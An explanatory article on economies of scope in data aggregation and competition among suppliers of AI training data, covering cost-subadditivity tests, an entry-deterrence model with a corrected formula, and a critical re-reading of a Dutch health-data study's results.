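# Economies of scope in data aggregation and competition between suppliers of AI training data

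## Data aggregators, AI training data and economies of scope

A data aggregator is a firm that combines data from several sources and sells either the result or a service built on it. Credit bureaus do this with repayment records from many lenders, and some firms that sell training data to AI developers do it with text, images and the written work of experts. A competition economist, regulator or data buyer has to determine whether combining sources lets an aggregator offer a better or cheaper product than a firm with only one source and, if so, whether that advantage gives it a reason to keep rivals out.

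Regulators already face both questions when companies merge. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of wearable devices, the European Commission feared that combining Fitbit's health records with Google's consumer databases would create barriers to entry in online advertising (Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues, *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, 2023). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined a planned merger of two picture archives, Getty Images and Shutterstock, which expected to save $150–200 million a year by combining their stock-image businesses. The summary of the CMA's final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), found no competition problem in stock images but found one in news, sport and entertainment pictures, where new suppliers find it hard to enter. The CMA would have allowed the merger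 if Shutterstock sold its business in those pictures, but Getty dropped the plan (CMA, *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*, 2026). Although the case concerned picture licensing rather than AI training, the savings were expected in one product and the harm in another, so evidence of the savings did not settle whether the merger would harm competition.

### From data producer to AI developer

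Data producers are the people and firms that generate or hold data and supply them to others. An aggregator gathers data from several producers, puts them into usable form and sells them to AI developers, who use them to train models. "Data intermediary" is the wider term for any firm between those who hold data and those who use them, including aggregators, brokers and marketplaces. According to the OECD's *Economic and social benefits of data access and sharing*, intermediaries find customers because most businesses and consumers do not work with raw data directly, but rely on others to extract and present the information, sometimes with inferred data added.

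*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes several forms of trade with AI developers. One is the licensed archive. The publisher News Corp, for example, lets OpenAI use its journalism for a limited period for a fee. Another is the platform feed, such as the access that the discussion site Reddit sells Google to what its users write. In July 2026, the Spanish outlet Qué! reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew that arrangement (*Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google*, 2026). A third form is data made to order. Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with specialists, pays those specialists to produce new material in their fields.

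In each of these examples, one firm collects the work of many people before it reaches the developer. The developer may be an aggregator too, if it licenses news from one supplier, forum posts from another and expert answers from a third, then sells access to the model trained on them. Anyone judging the market therefore has to establish where in the supply chain the data is combined. If the gain from combining data arises only when the developer mixes data from different suppliers, it gives no single supplier an advantage, however large it is.

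### Rows, columns and re-use

People use "economies of scope in data" to mean more than one thing, and often confuse it with economies of scale. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues clear up part of the confusion by treating a dataset as a spreadsheet. For example, an aggregator might predict who will need hospital care using a spreadsheet with a row for each of 10,000 patients and columns for age, weight and blood pressure.

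Suppose the aggregator adds another 10,000 patients and records the same three facts about each. If its predictions improve, it has economies of scale in data, the gain from more observations of the same kind. If it instead keeps the original patients and adds a column listing the medicines each one takes, any improvement comes from economies of scope in aggregation, the gain from combining different kinds of data. The number of rows has to stay fixed while columns are added, or nobody can tell which of the two produced the improvement. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues criticize some earlier authors for crediting "larger and more diverse" datasets with a single, undivided benefit.

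A hospital can use the same table, unchanged, to plan its beds while a drug company uses it to plan a trial, and nobody has to collect the data twice. This saving, in which one dataset or facility serves several products, is an economy of scope in re-use. It lowers cost, whereas economies of scope in aggregation increase what can be done with the data. *Economies of scope in the aggregation of health-related data* (Hocuk, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), an earlier working paper by some of the same researchers, makes the same distinction.

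Re-use is a much older idea. Its classical sources are *Economies of scope* (Panzar and Willig, 1981) and Teece (1980), neither of which was concerned with data. In their sense, economies of scope exist when one firm can make two products at a lower total cost than two separate firms. Panzar and Willig showed that such savings imply inputs shared by several product lines. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) gives everyday examples: a machine that makes more than one product, knowledge of one product that helps with a related one, a single management team, and a brand that advertises the whole range.

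Teece argued that a firm with a half-idle machine does not have to start a second product line, since it could rent out the spare hours to a company that already makes the second product. If the firm keeps the work in-house, that may be because spare capacity is hard to trade. Similarly, the owners of two datasets that are worth more together could merge, but one could also license its data to the other. Anyone who argues for a single owner because the combined data is worth more must therefore also explain why a licence would not work.

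Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox" in which a buyer cannot judge the quality of data without examining them, but may be able to copy the data after doing so. Inspection also does not reveal whether the seller had the legal right to sell. Both problems make trade between strangers harder and create a role for established intermediaries.

### Which data add to each other

Adding columns to a dataset does not always make it more useful. Two datasets are complements when having one makes the other more valuable. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues give the example of prices and quantities sold for the same goods. A shop needs both to estimate how much sales fall when it raises a price. Datasets are substitutes when they contain much the same information. For example, if a dataset already records patients' weight in kilograms, their weight in pounds adds nothing. A column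 unrelated to the outcome can make a model's predictions worse, because the model may fit chance patterns in it.

Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues offer two definitions of economies of scope in data aggregation, one more demanding than the other. Under the first, they exist when the merged dataset yields more useful pieces of information than the separate datasets yield in total. If one dataset answers three questions and the other answers two, the merged dataset has to answer at least six. Under the second, the merged dataset need only be more accurate than the better of the two separate datasets. If the separate datasets give correct predictions for 70% and 65% of patients, a merged dataset that reaches 75% meets this definition.

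Economists call a combination superadditive when it is worth more than the sum of its parts used separately, and subadditive when it is worth less. Of the two definitions of economies of scope, the first is superadditivity counted in pieces of information. The second is a weaker condition, which Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues measure. Hocuk and colleagues write that where economies of scope in aggregation exist, the pool is worth more than the sum of the separate datasets. Better accuracy alone does not establish this, because it also depends on what a buyer would pay for five more correct predictions in every hundred and on what the separate datasets would have earned.

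The spreadsheet also fits some AI training data badly. A newspaper archive and a set of worked chemistry problems share no rows, such as patients or customers, to which the second source could add columns. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues mention a broader definition that covers such cases, in which scope grows with the number of different sources or the diversity of the data. For text, images and code, adding columns has to mean adding more kinds of source.

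### Nonrival, but not always open to all

A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts rival goods, such as a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, with a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use at once without depleting them. Existing data are nonrival, and economies of scope in re-use depend on this.

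Firms can share finished data, but they compete for the time of the people who produce it. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues note that a person using one app is not producing data for a competing app at that moment. The same is true of data commissioned from experts. A chemist's finished answers can go to ten developers, but the chemist can't produce other data while writing them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that heavy use can spoil even a finished dataset. For example, once a test's questions have leaked into the training data of many models, the test no longer measures those models' abilities well.

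A good is excludable when its holder can stop others from using it, which is a separate question from whether they are allowed to use it. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms can make data highly excludable by encrypting large datasets and monitoring who has access. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data only partially excludable because it is so easy to copy. Each description fits some data. Sensor records from a fleet of cars are stored on the owner's servers, while a public web page is open to any program that visits it. A holder can also change how excludable its data is. Reddit planned to start testing a version of its site open only to logged-in users in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its content, as Vargas (2026) reported in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*.

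Data are nonrival, so everyone could use them at once, but Jones and Tonetti argue that a firm may hoard its data for fear that a buyer will use them to take its place in the market. The two kinds of economies of scope support different policies, since savings from re-use favor spreading data widely and gains from aggregation favor combining them in large pools. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues think these aims can be compatible, because several firms can hold rights to use the same pool.

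### Buyers of data and the threat of entry

Aggregators compete both for customers and as buyers of data. A market with many sellers and one buyer is a monopsony, and one with two buyers is a duopsony. A single buyer has a reason to buy less than it could use. If producers will supply 100 records at $1 each but want $2 each to supply 200, and the buyer must pay everyone the same price, buying 200 instead of 100 raises its bill from $100 to $400. The second hundred records therefore cost it $3 each, although the price is only $2. When a second aggregator buys from the same producers, its purchases raise the price that both pay.

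The incumbent is the aggregator already in the market, and the challenger is the one that may enter. *Entry deterrence by exploiting economies of scope in data aggregation* (Guijarro, Vidal and Pla, 2025) studies a case in which both can buy from one producer, but only the incumbent can buy from another, which makes that second producer an exclusive source. The paper describes the possible outcomes in terms that go back to the economist Joe Bain's work of 1956. To illustrate these terms, suppose that the challenger would have to spend $8 million to set up.

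If the challenger could expect to earn only $6 million after paying for its data, it would stay out whatever the incumbent did. Entry is then blockaded, and the incumbent runs its business as if no challenger existed. If the challenger could expect $10 million, it would enter unless something changed. The incumbent might buy more from its exclusive source than it otherwise would. This can make the other producer's data more valuable to the incumbent, so it buys more of that too and drives up the price. If this cuts the challenger's expected earnings to $8 million, entry is no longer profitable, and the incumbent has deterred it. If the additional data would cost the incumbent more than it would lose by sharing the market, it does better to accommodate the challenger, which means letting it in and adjusting its own purchases to the new competition.

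Blockade and deterrence look alike from outside because both leave one aggregator and no rival. To tell them apart, an investigator has to estimate what the incumbent would have bought if nobody had threatened to enter. The difference matters because a regulator could forbid the conduct that deters entry. Under blockade there is no such conduct, so any remedy has to address something else, such as access to the exclusive source.

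### The order of the judgement

The analysis can start with cost, by comparing bills to check whether one firm obtains and handles two sources for less than two firms would. The next step is to measure how much combining the data improves prediction and the training of AI models, which a comparison of bills cannot measure. An aggregator with neither a saving nor a gain has no economies of scope to use against rivals. It might still hurt them by denying them a source they cannot do without, but that is a separate complaint that needs different evidence.

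Where there is a real advantage, the next step is to assess the incumbent's incentive to block a challenger by comparing what it would earn alone, what it would earn beside the challenger, and what keeping the challenger out would cost. This calculation must be repeated for data that a producer can copy and sell to both aggregators, because a model in which each record goes to only one buyer treats data like rice, a physical good that can't be copied. The answer then depends on the facts of the particular market, whether that is data brokerage or the newer trade in AI training data. These facts include who holds exclusive contracts, whether buyers use several suppliers at once, and whether challengers have managed to enter.

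## Working out whether combining sources lowers unit cost

To compare bills, an investigator needs three totals. Let C(A) be what a firm spends to supply dataset A in a form that customers can use, C(B) the cost of supplying dataset B, and C(A,B) the cost to one firm of supplying both. Economies of scope exist when

C(A,B) < C(A) + C(B)

Costs that meet this condition are subadditive, which counts in favor of combining, whereas subadditive value counts against it.

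Triebs, Saal and colleagues, in *Estimating Economies of Scale and Scope with Flexible Technology*, give the usual measure of how large the saving is:

degree of scope economies = [C(A) + C(B) − C(A,B)] / C(A,B)

Suppose a data pipeline, meaning the staff, software and machines that turn raw material into a saleable dataset, costs $6 million a year whether it handles one dataset or two. Each dataset also needs $2 million of work that does not help produce the other. Two firms with one dataset each spend $8 million apiece, or $16 million in total, while one firm with both datasets spends $10 million. The saving is $6 million, so the degree of scope economies is 6/10, or 0.6. The single firm spends 37.5% less than the two separate firms, not 60% less, because the formula divides the saving by the joint cost rather than by the separate firms' total. A degree of zero means that combining the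 datasets does not change the total cost, and a negative degree means that separate firms are cheaper.

The result holds only for particular amounts of each product, according to Macmillan's textbook account. It also depends on the rival chosen for the comparison. Suppose the same pipeline can handle ten datasets. One firm with all ten spends $26 million, while ten firms with one each spend $80 million in total, so the degree of economies of scope is 2.1. Two firms with five datasets each spend only $32 million together, which lowers the degree to 0.23. An incumbent that wants to look efficient has a reason to choose the first comparison, but the second is more relevant when a challenger has several sources of its own.

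C(A,B) can be calculated from an aggregator's accounts, but C(A) and C(B) are the costs of separate firms that may not exist. Estimating them by deleting one dataset's expenses from the accounts can mislead, because a firm with one source may work differently. Triebs and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on publicly owned US electric utilities, some of which only generated power, some only distributed it and some did both. Most earlier studies had used a single cost formula for all types of firm and set the missing product to zero. A single formula did not fit the utilities' records, and the estimated economies of scope changed once each type had its own. If a data firm with one source could manage with a simpler pipeline costing $3 million, each separate firm in the first example would spend $5 million, the two together would spend $10 million, and the economies of scope would disappear.

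The absence of firms that use only one source does not prove that combining sources costs less. Triebs and colleagues note that an industry's structure can reflect regulation or history as well as cost.

### Which costs one firm can share

The table lists an aggregator's main tasks and divides each into work that can serve several sources and work that must be repeated for each source.

| Task | What several sources can share | What each source still needs |
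|---|---|---|
| Crawling (collecting web pages automatically) | The crawler program and the engineers who maintain it | Machine time and storage for every page |
| Cleaning | Software for common formats | Decisions about what each field means and whether to keep it |
| Removing duplicates | The program and the index of what the firm already holds | A check of every new record |
| Matching records about the same person or thing | A common set of identifiers | Linking the source's records to those identifiers |
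| Clearing rights | Lawyers and standard contracts | Negotiation with each owner, and the fee |
| Selling | Sales staff, brand and billing | Samples and explanations of each dataset |

Crawling has the clearest public prices. *How to crawl a quarter billion webpages in 40 hours* (Nielsen, 2012) describes a crawl of 250 million pages for just under $580, or $2.32 per million pages. *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* (Chan, 2025) describes a crawl of 1.005 billion pages for $462, or $0.46 per million, about a fifth of Nielsen's rate. A company would also have to pay engineers to build and run the crawler, and their wages can easily exceed these bills. The non-profit Common Crawl, which publishes regular crawls of the web, collected 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl, which would cost about $1,000 at Chan's rate. According to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*,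 a profile based on tax filings, the organization paid its executive director and chief technology officer a combined total of about $352,000 in 2024.

Spreading those wages over many sources saves money, but separate aggregators can share the cost too. Card's *Financing Common Crawl* found that the organization had received about $4 million from the foundation of its president, Gilad Elbaz, from 2007 through 2022, and $155,000 from Microsoft. Those gifts paid for crawls that any aggregator could use, so an incumbent that relies on those crawls has no crawling advantage over a challenger. Firms could also share costs through a commercial contractor. If it ran the $6 million pipeline from the first example for two firms and charged each $3 million, each firm would spend $5 million in total and neither would gain by merging.

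Few public figures exist for the later tasks, but the health study by Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues shows some of the work involved. They joined answers from a Dutch household survey to the national register of prescribed medicines. The survey began with 2,007 variables, and they kept 512 after removing, among others, free-text answers, questions that everyone had answered the same way and questions with more than 70% of the answers missing. The register's 187 variables were already clean, but the researchers first had to rearrange the prescriptions into standard drug categories, so experience with one source saved them little work on the other.

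The cost of rights is harder to classify. *Machine Data* (Calzolari, Cheysson and Rovatti, 2023) models an aggregator that pools readings from industrial equipment, such as electric motors in different factories. The aggregator's fixed cost of setting up its analysis produces economies of scope, because it pays this once however many factories join. Its cost per unit of data, which includes some legal expenses, produces none. A third cost rises with the value of the result, because a more valuable result attracts more ownership disputes and cyberattacks. This cost works against combining data. If two datasets are worth 10% more together than apart, combining them raises it by 10%.

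The best figures on selling and management come from manufacturing. Koh and Raval used surveys of large US manufacturers from 1974 to 1977, which separated spending on a single line of business from spending that served the whole firm. In the average line with shared inputs, the firm's shared spending on management and marketing was 270% larger than the line's own. For capital, such as buildings and machines, the shared amount was only 20% larger. Yet when they simulated mergers between firms with no product lines in common, pooling the shared inputs raised revenue by only 1.5% to 2.4% on average, partly because firms could replace shared inputs with separate ones fairly easily. Data aggregators may differ from manufacturers, but the result suggests that a large shared budget does not necessarily mean a large saving.

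The largest cost may be the labor of the people who create the data, which an aggregator cannot spread across sources. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what this labor would have cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The estimate was at least ten times the cost of the training run for every model, and it reached 300 times for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3. Developers almost never pay these sums. If they did, the degree of scope economies would be much lower, because the shared pipeline would account for a smaller part of total cost. For example, if the source-specific cost in the first example rose from $2 million to $60 million, two firms would spend $132 million and one firm would spend $126 million. The saving would still be $6 million, but the degree would fall from 0.6 to 0.05.

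### Cost per unit of effective data

The test so far treats A and B as two products that share a pipeline, so it leaves out any gain from using them together. One way to include that gain is to divide cost by effective data, meaning the amount of single-source data that would be worth as much as the combination.

Guijarro and colleagues provide a function for this, although it needs a correction. Let a and b be the amounts of data from two sources and s the strength of the economies of scope, which they write as δ. In its corrected form, the function is

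effective data = [(1+a)^(1/(1+s)) + (1+b)^(1/(1+s)) − 1]^(1+s) − 1

When s is 0, the powers drop out and effective data is a + b. When s is 1, effective data is (√(1 + a) + √(1 + b) − 1)² − 1. If a firm buys one unit of data, half from each source, each square root is 1.225. Their sum less 1 is 1.449, and the square of that is 2.10, so the firm has the equivalent of 1.10 units.

For s = 1, the same formula can also take a form that makes the gain easier to see:

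effective data = a + b + 2(√(1+a) − 1)(√(1+b) − 1)

The last term is the gain from combining. It is zero if either source is missing, so a firm with only one source gets exactly the data it bought.

In the web version of Guijarro and colleagues' paper, equation 6 lacks the "− 1" inside the square brackets. Without it, a firm with no data has three units of effective data when s is 1, and a firm with half a unit from each source has 5 units instead of 1.10. Even with no economies of scope, the omission adds one unit to the firm's effective data. Only the incumbent combines two sources in their model, so the omission favors the incumbent. Readers who rely on the paper's numerical results about entry would need to check which version of the equation produced them.

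The corrected form follows from the work of Calzolari and colleagues, on which Guijarro and colleagues base their model. The method is to transform each source's contribution, add the results, and then reverse the transformation. Calzolari and colleagues require the value of having no data to be zero. In their worked example, the last step turns an amount v into (1+v)^(1+s) − 1, so the first step must turn v into (1+v)^(1/(1+s)) − 1. The sum of two transformed contributions therefore contains two "− 1" terms. The last step adds 1 to this sum before raising it to a power, which cancels one "− 1" and leaves the other inside the brackets.

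An analyst should not reuse a value of s from one market in another. The 10% gain in the example depends on the unit of measurement as well as on s. If the firm measured the same data in units one-tenth the size, it would have 5 units from each source, and the formula would give 14.2 effective units, a gain of 42%. To keep the gain at 10%, s would have to change with the unit. The papers also apply the formula at different points. Calzolari and colleagues combine the values of datasets after allowing for diminishing returns within each one, while Guijarro and colleagues combine the amounts of data first and then allow for diminishing returns. In either case, s has to come from measurements of what the combined data can do.

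### Separating economies of scope from a cheaper second supplier

In Guijarro and colleagues' model, making d units of data costs a producer cd², where c is higher for less efficient producers. Each additional unit costs more to make than the last, so a larger order raises the price of every unit. The price is 2cd per unit and the total payment is 2cd², so buying twice as much from one producer costs four times as much. Their numerical example sets c at 2/3 for one producer and 5/6 for the other. The table gives the cost of one effective unit at those values.

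| How the aggregator obtains one effective unit | Data bought | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| From the cheaper producer alone | 1 | 1.33 |
| Equal amounts from both, no economies of scope (s = 0) | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal amounts from both, with economies of scope (s = 1) | 0.457 + 0.457 | 0.63 |

Between the first row and the last, combining sources cuts the aggregator's cost by 0.71, or more than half. Of this saving, 0.58, or 83%, already appears in the second row, where there are no economies of scope. The aggregator saves this 0.58 because it buys only half a unit from each producer and so does not bid up either one's price. A second producer with the same costs would bring the same saving even if it sold exactly the same kind of data as the first.

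The subadditive test avoids this mistake if both sides of the comparison involve the same purchases. Suppose one firm buys half a unit from the first producer for 0.33 and another buys half a unit from the second for 0.42, a total of 0.75. Without economies of scope, a single firm also pays 0.75 for both halves, so the degree is zero. With economies of scope, a single firm pays 0.63 for one effective unit while the two separate firms still pay 0.75 for their two halves, so the degree is 0.20. Using 1.33 instead of 0.75 as the separate firms' total would give 1.13, more than five times the correct figure.

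Another check is to hold prices constant, as Triebs and colleagues do when they compare costs "at a given vector of input prices". With economies of scope, the aggregator needs 0.914 units of data instead of 1, or 8.6% less. At the prices in the second row, this would lower its payment from 0.75 to 0.69. The payment falls further, to 0.63, because buying less data lowers the price that each producer receives, so strictly the economy of scope is only the 8.6% reduction in the data needed.

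The corrected formula also allows negative values of s, which neither paper uses but which can represent sources that partly repeat each other. If s is −0.5, half a unit from each source gives only 0.87 effective units. To get one effective unit, the aggregator has to buy 0.58 units from each producer, at a total cost of 1.01. This wastes data but is still 24% cheaper than buying everything from one producer. An aggregator's bill can therefore fall when it adds a source, even if there are diseconomies of scope.

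An investigator can compare quotes for three purchases: the whole order from one supplier, the order split between two suppliers of the same kind of data, and the order split between suppliers of different kinds of data. The difference in cost between the first two is the benefit of a second supplier. Any further saving in the third, per unit of effective data and at the same prices, is evidence of economies of scope. If quotes are not available, the investigator can at least check invoices to see whether the price per record rises with the size of the order. It may well rise for material commissioned from experts, because a larger order means recruiting people who want more pay. If a publisher charges a flat fee for its whole archive, payments do not follow 2cd² and the figures in the table do not apply.

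In this model, half of every payment to a producer covers its cost and half is profit. Using a second supplier saves the aggregator 0.58, of which 0.29 is a real reduction in the cost of making data and 0.29 is profit that producers no longer earn. A competition authority that counted the full 0.58 as an efficiency would be including the producers' lost profit as a gain to society.

### Costs that rise as sources are added

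Some costs arise only when a firm combines sources, so they appear in C(A,B) but not in C(A) or C(B). In the first example, a $6 million cost of joining the sources would cancel the saving from the shared pipeline.

Each additional source can cost more to join than the last. If a firm has to reconcile every source with every other, two sources make one pair, five make ten and ten make forty-five. Suppose the pipeline costs $6 million, each source $2 million and each pair $0.5 million. The average cost per source falls from $8 million with one source to $5.25 million with two and $4.20 million with five, then rises to $4.85 million with ten. At first the firm saves by spreading the cost of the pipeline over more sources, but the cost of reconciling them eventually outweighs that saving. A common identifier can prevent much of the increase by letting the firm link each source to one list instead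 of to every other source. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues had such an identifier, a unique ID for each member of the survey panel that allowed matching with the national records.

Without such an ID, a firm has to match people by details such as name and date of birth, and will sometimes attach one person's records to another. If each added source puts the wrong information in 5% of rows, and the errors are independent, only 77% of the rows are entirely correct after five additions. Some records may also have no match. In the Dutch study, 92% of the survey participants appeared in the medicines data. The researchers had also selected records on mental healthcare, social assistance and disability benefits, but dropped them because too few survey participants appeared in them. A firm that had bought those records and then dropped them would have paid for columns it couldn't use. If it had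 instead kept only the people who appeared in every source, it would have gained columns but lost rows, and so lost some economies of scale to gain economies of scope.

Licences can also conflict. If one source permits commercial use for two years and another permits only research, the firm can use the combined dataset only for research and only for two years. To use the data in other ways, it has to record where each item came from and be able to remove one source without rebuilding the whole dataset. In the Dutch study, the rules for one set of records limited what the researchers could do with the other. They could include only survey participants who had consented to the link, and had to match the records inside the statistics office's secure computer system.

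Finally, some of the added variables may be irrelevant or redundant, but the aggregator still has to obtain, clean and store them. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues removed one variable from each strongly correlated pair. Even at their most lenient threshold, a correlation of 0.9, this eliminated 22 variables they had already collected and prepared. An irrelevant variable that also makes predictions worse raises unit cost both by increasing the aggregator's spending and by reducing its effective data.

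## Testing whether combined data predict better

An investigator can find the cost of combining data in accounts and invoices, but has to measure the benefit by experiment. The usual method is to train a model to predict something about people or products, give it more data, and check whether its predictions improve. The result depends on the baseline used for comparison, so the investigator must choose the baseline first.

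### Three standards of comparison

Suppose 1,000 records from factory A earn a firm $100,000 on their own, and 1,000 records from factory B do the same. The weakest standard, best-single, requires the combined 2,000 records to earn more than the better dataset alone, which here means more than $100,000. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues apply this standard to accuracy. The equal-amount standard requires the combination to earn more than 2,000 records from one factory would, so if those would earn $130,000, the combination must earn more than $130,000. Calzolari and colleagues define economies of scope this way, and a firm's effective data exceed the data it has bought only if the combination meets this standard. The sum standard, or superadditivity, requires the combination to earn more than the two datasets' separate earnings added together, which here means more than $200,000.

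A combination that earns $120,000 meets only the best-single standard. At $150,000 it also meets the equal-amount standard, and above $200,000 it meets all three. This ranking of the standards holds when each additional record adds less than the last, but it can fail when a model is useless until it has enough data. If 2,000 records from factory A would earn $250,000, a combination that earns $210,000 exceeds the sum but earns less than A's records alone would, so the gain comes from scale rather than scope.

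For columns, a simple formula shows how far apart the best-single and sum standards can be. Suppose each of two columns has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. Each then explains 9% of the variation in the outcome (0.3 squared), where 100% would mean perfect prediction. In a linear model, the two together explain

share explained = 18% / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the columns.

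| Correlation between the columns (r) | Share explained by both | Compared with 9% for one column and 18% for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | Just above the best single column |
| 0 | 18% | Equal to the sum |
| −0.5 | 36% | Twice the sum |

Each column mixes useful information with noise. When both columns rise with the outcome but move in opposite directions, the noise in one tends to cancel the noise in the other. Even a column uncorrelated with the outcome can help cancel noise. Suppose patients' nervousness is uncorrelated with their illness but raises their blood pressure. Recording nervousness then makes it possible to correct the blood-pressure readings. If blood pressure alone explains 9% of the variation in illness, and its correlation with nervousness is 0.5, the two columns together explain 12%.

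### Running the test

The procedure for columns has five steps:

1. Choose the people or things to study, keep the same ones throughout to exclude economies of scale, and set some aside for checking the predictions.
2. Train a model on a small random share of the columns, such as 5%, and record its accuracy on the rows set aside.
3. Add another random 5%, train the model again and record the new accuracy. Continue until the model has every column.
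4. Repeat with other random orders, algorithms and outcomes.
5. Remove one column from each strongly correlated pair and run the whole test again, using several limits on the permitted correlation.

Columns should be added in random order, because adding the best ones first will make the gains shrink whatever the data are like. If several rows describe the same person, they should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the model may do well by recognizing people from the training data.

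This procedure measures how much adding columns improves prediction. To judge a merger between two particular datasets, the investigator also needs to train one model on the first dataset, one on the second and one on both. A random share of the merged columns will usually include columns from both datasets, so a model trained on it does not show how well either owner could predict alone.

### The Dutch health study

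Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues ran the column test on the Dutch household survey and medicines register described above. Their study appeared in *Information Economics and Policy* in 2025, but the figures here come from the October 2023 manuscript. The researchers converted the 35 cleaned variables that had several possible answers, such as marital status, into 143 yes-or-no columns, which gave them a table of 807 columns and 22,792 rows.

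The researchers predicted two of the survey's answers: how people rated their own health, and how far physical or emotional problems had hindered their activities in the past month. They used two algorithms for each. Logistic regression gives every column a weight and adds up the results to estimate a probability, while a random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of questions. The researchers also varied the years covered, the limit on correlation and the random selection of columns, which gave 48 set-ups. They report 864 runs in total, but their breakdowns by correlation limit and by share of columns each add up to 848.

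They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a model labels 100 people as unwell, 60 of them correctly, and misses another 60 unwell people. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 60%. Its recall, the share of unwell people it finds, is 50%. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 54.5%. The researchers averaged the scores for each category of answer, so that a rare answer counted as much as a common one. The scores ranged from 35.7 to 56.3, with an average of 48.3.

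The main result is an elasticity, the percentage change in the F1 score when the number of columns rises by 1%. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.132 across three versions of the regression. Doubling the number of columns would therefore raise the average F1 score by about 6% to 10%, from 48.3 to between 51.3 and 52.9.

The top of that range, 0.132, applies only to logistic regression predicting self-rated health from the longer period of data, although the study presents it as an average. In the same equation, the elasticity is 0.040 lower for a random forest, 0.033 lower for the other outcome and 0.010 lower for the shorter period, so it is 0.049 when all three apply. The average over the eight combinations is about 0.09, and the other two equations give the same average. A better summary is that doubling the columns adds about 6.5%, or three points.

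The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the study's text suggests. The text describes the advantage of a random forest as "only 0.09 points", but the equation uses logarithms, so the coefficient of 0.090 means a score about 9% higher. A firm would need 2.7 times as many columns to gain as much from data. A challenger with a random forest could therefore match an incumbent that had more than twice as many columns but used logistic regression. *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that incumbents with large stocks of data can lose ground to rivals with more sophisticated algorithms.

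The estimate covers a limited range of cases. The researchers also tried to predict chronic lung disease and the use of respiratory medicines, but left these out of the main analysis because the variation in the scores was too uneven for their regressions. For the same reason they excluded models with 10% or less of the columns, where one important column can change the score sharply, although a challenger might well start in that range. The scores may also be too high if the researchers did not keep each person's rows together when they split the data. The panel has about 7,500 members, so many people must fill more than one row, and the researchers shuffled the data before splitting them.

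### When columns repeat each other

To see whether complementary columns bring larger gains, Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues repeated the test with three limits on the correlation between columns. A lower limit removes more of the columns that resemble another column. The table gives their elasticities and the scores their equations imply for a model with a fifth or three-fifths of the columns.

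| Correlation limit | Elasticity | Gain from doubling the columns | Score with 20% of columns | Score with 60% of columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 8.2% | 42.5 | 48.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.071 | 5.0% | 46.1 | 49.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 4.9% | 46.6 | 50.3 |

The study's text describes tightening the limit from 0.7 to 0.5 as reducing economies of scope, but its table shows a rise of 0.043. The text also concludes that complementarity has decreasing returns. If anything, the figures suggest increasing returns, because tightening the limit from 0.9 to 0.7 adds only 0.002, well within the margin of error.

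The strictest limit on correlation between columns produces the steepest gains as columns are added, but also the lowest scores. When many columns are correlated, a small random sample probably includes a close substitute for each important column, so it already predicts fairly well and adding columns helps less. A buyer who wants accuracy might therefore keep the correlated columns. For an investigator, the rate of improvement matters more, because it indicates how far a firm with few columns would fall behind one with many.

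Correlation is also an imperfect measure of complementarity. The researchers ignored its sign, so they removed pairs with strong negative correlations along with those with strong positive ones. In the formula above, two columns that both rise with the outcome complement each other most when they are negatively correlated, so the filter may have removed some of the best combinations.

### Returns to scope

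Returns to scope describe how the gain from adding a column changes as the number of columns grows. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues divided their runs into four groups by number of columns and estimated the elasticity in each. The last column of this table converts the elasticities into F1 points, using the scores that the equations imply.

| Group of runs | Elasticity | Points gained from another 1% of all columns |
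|---|---|---|
| Fewest columns | 0.112 | 0.25, starting from 20% of columns |
| Second group | 0.117 | 0.14, starting from 40% |
| Third group | 0.132 | 0.11, starting from 60% |
| Most columns (over 69.1%) | 0.099 | 0.06, starting from 90% |

The manuscript prints the last elasticity as 0.009, which must be a mistake. That value would imply a typical score of about 34 in the group with the most columns, lower than any score in the study. In each of the other two versions of the regression, the average elasticity for this group is about 0.10.

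The researchers conclude that returns increase until a model has 69.1% of the columns and diminish after that. The evidence for the increase is weak, because the elasticity rises from 0.112 to 0.132, which is less than the second figure's standard error of 0.039. Elasticity is also the wrong measure, because 1% of a wide table is more columns than 1% of a narrow one. By the study's own definition, returns increase only if each equal addition brings a larger gain than the last. The gain falls from 0.25 points to 0.06, so returns diminish throughout. This weakens the researchers' warning that increasing returns to scope could be a barrier to entry.

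Returns from adding columns can also increase. Suppose a firm has so many rows that it knows every correlation exactly, and it adds columns in random order. Suppose the correlations are independent of each other and average zero, and one column explains 1% of the variation in the outcome on average. Ten columns then explain roughly 11%, and twenty explain roughly 27%. The second ten add more than the first ten because each new column can help remove noise from the earlier ones, as nervousness did for blood pressure. If the average correlation is positive, the first columns overlap and returns diminish, but returns can start to increase once the model has accounted for the overlap.

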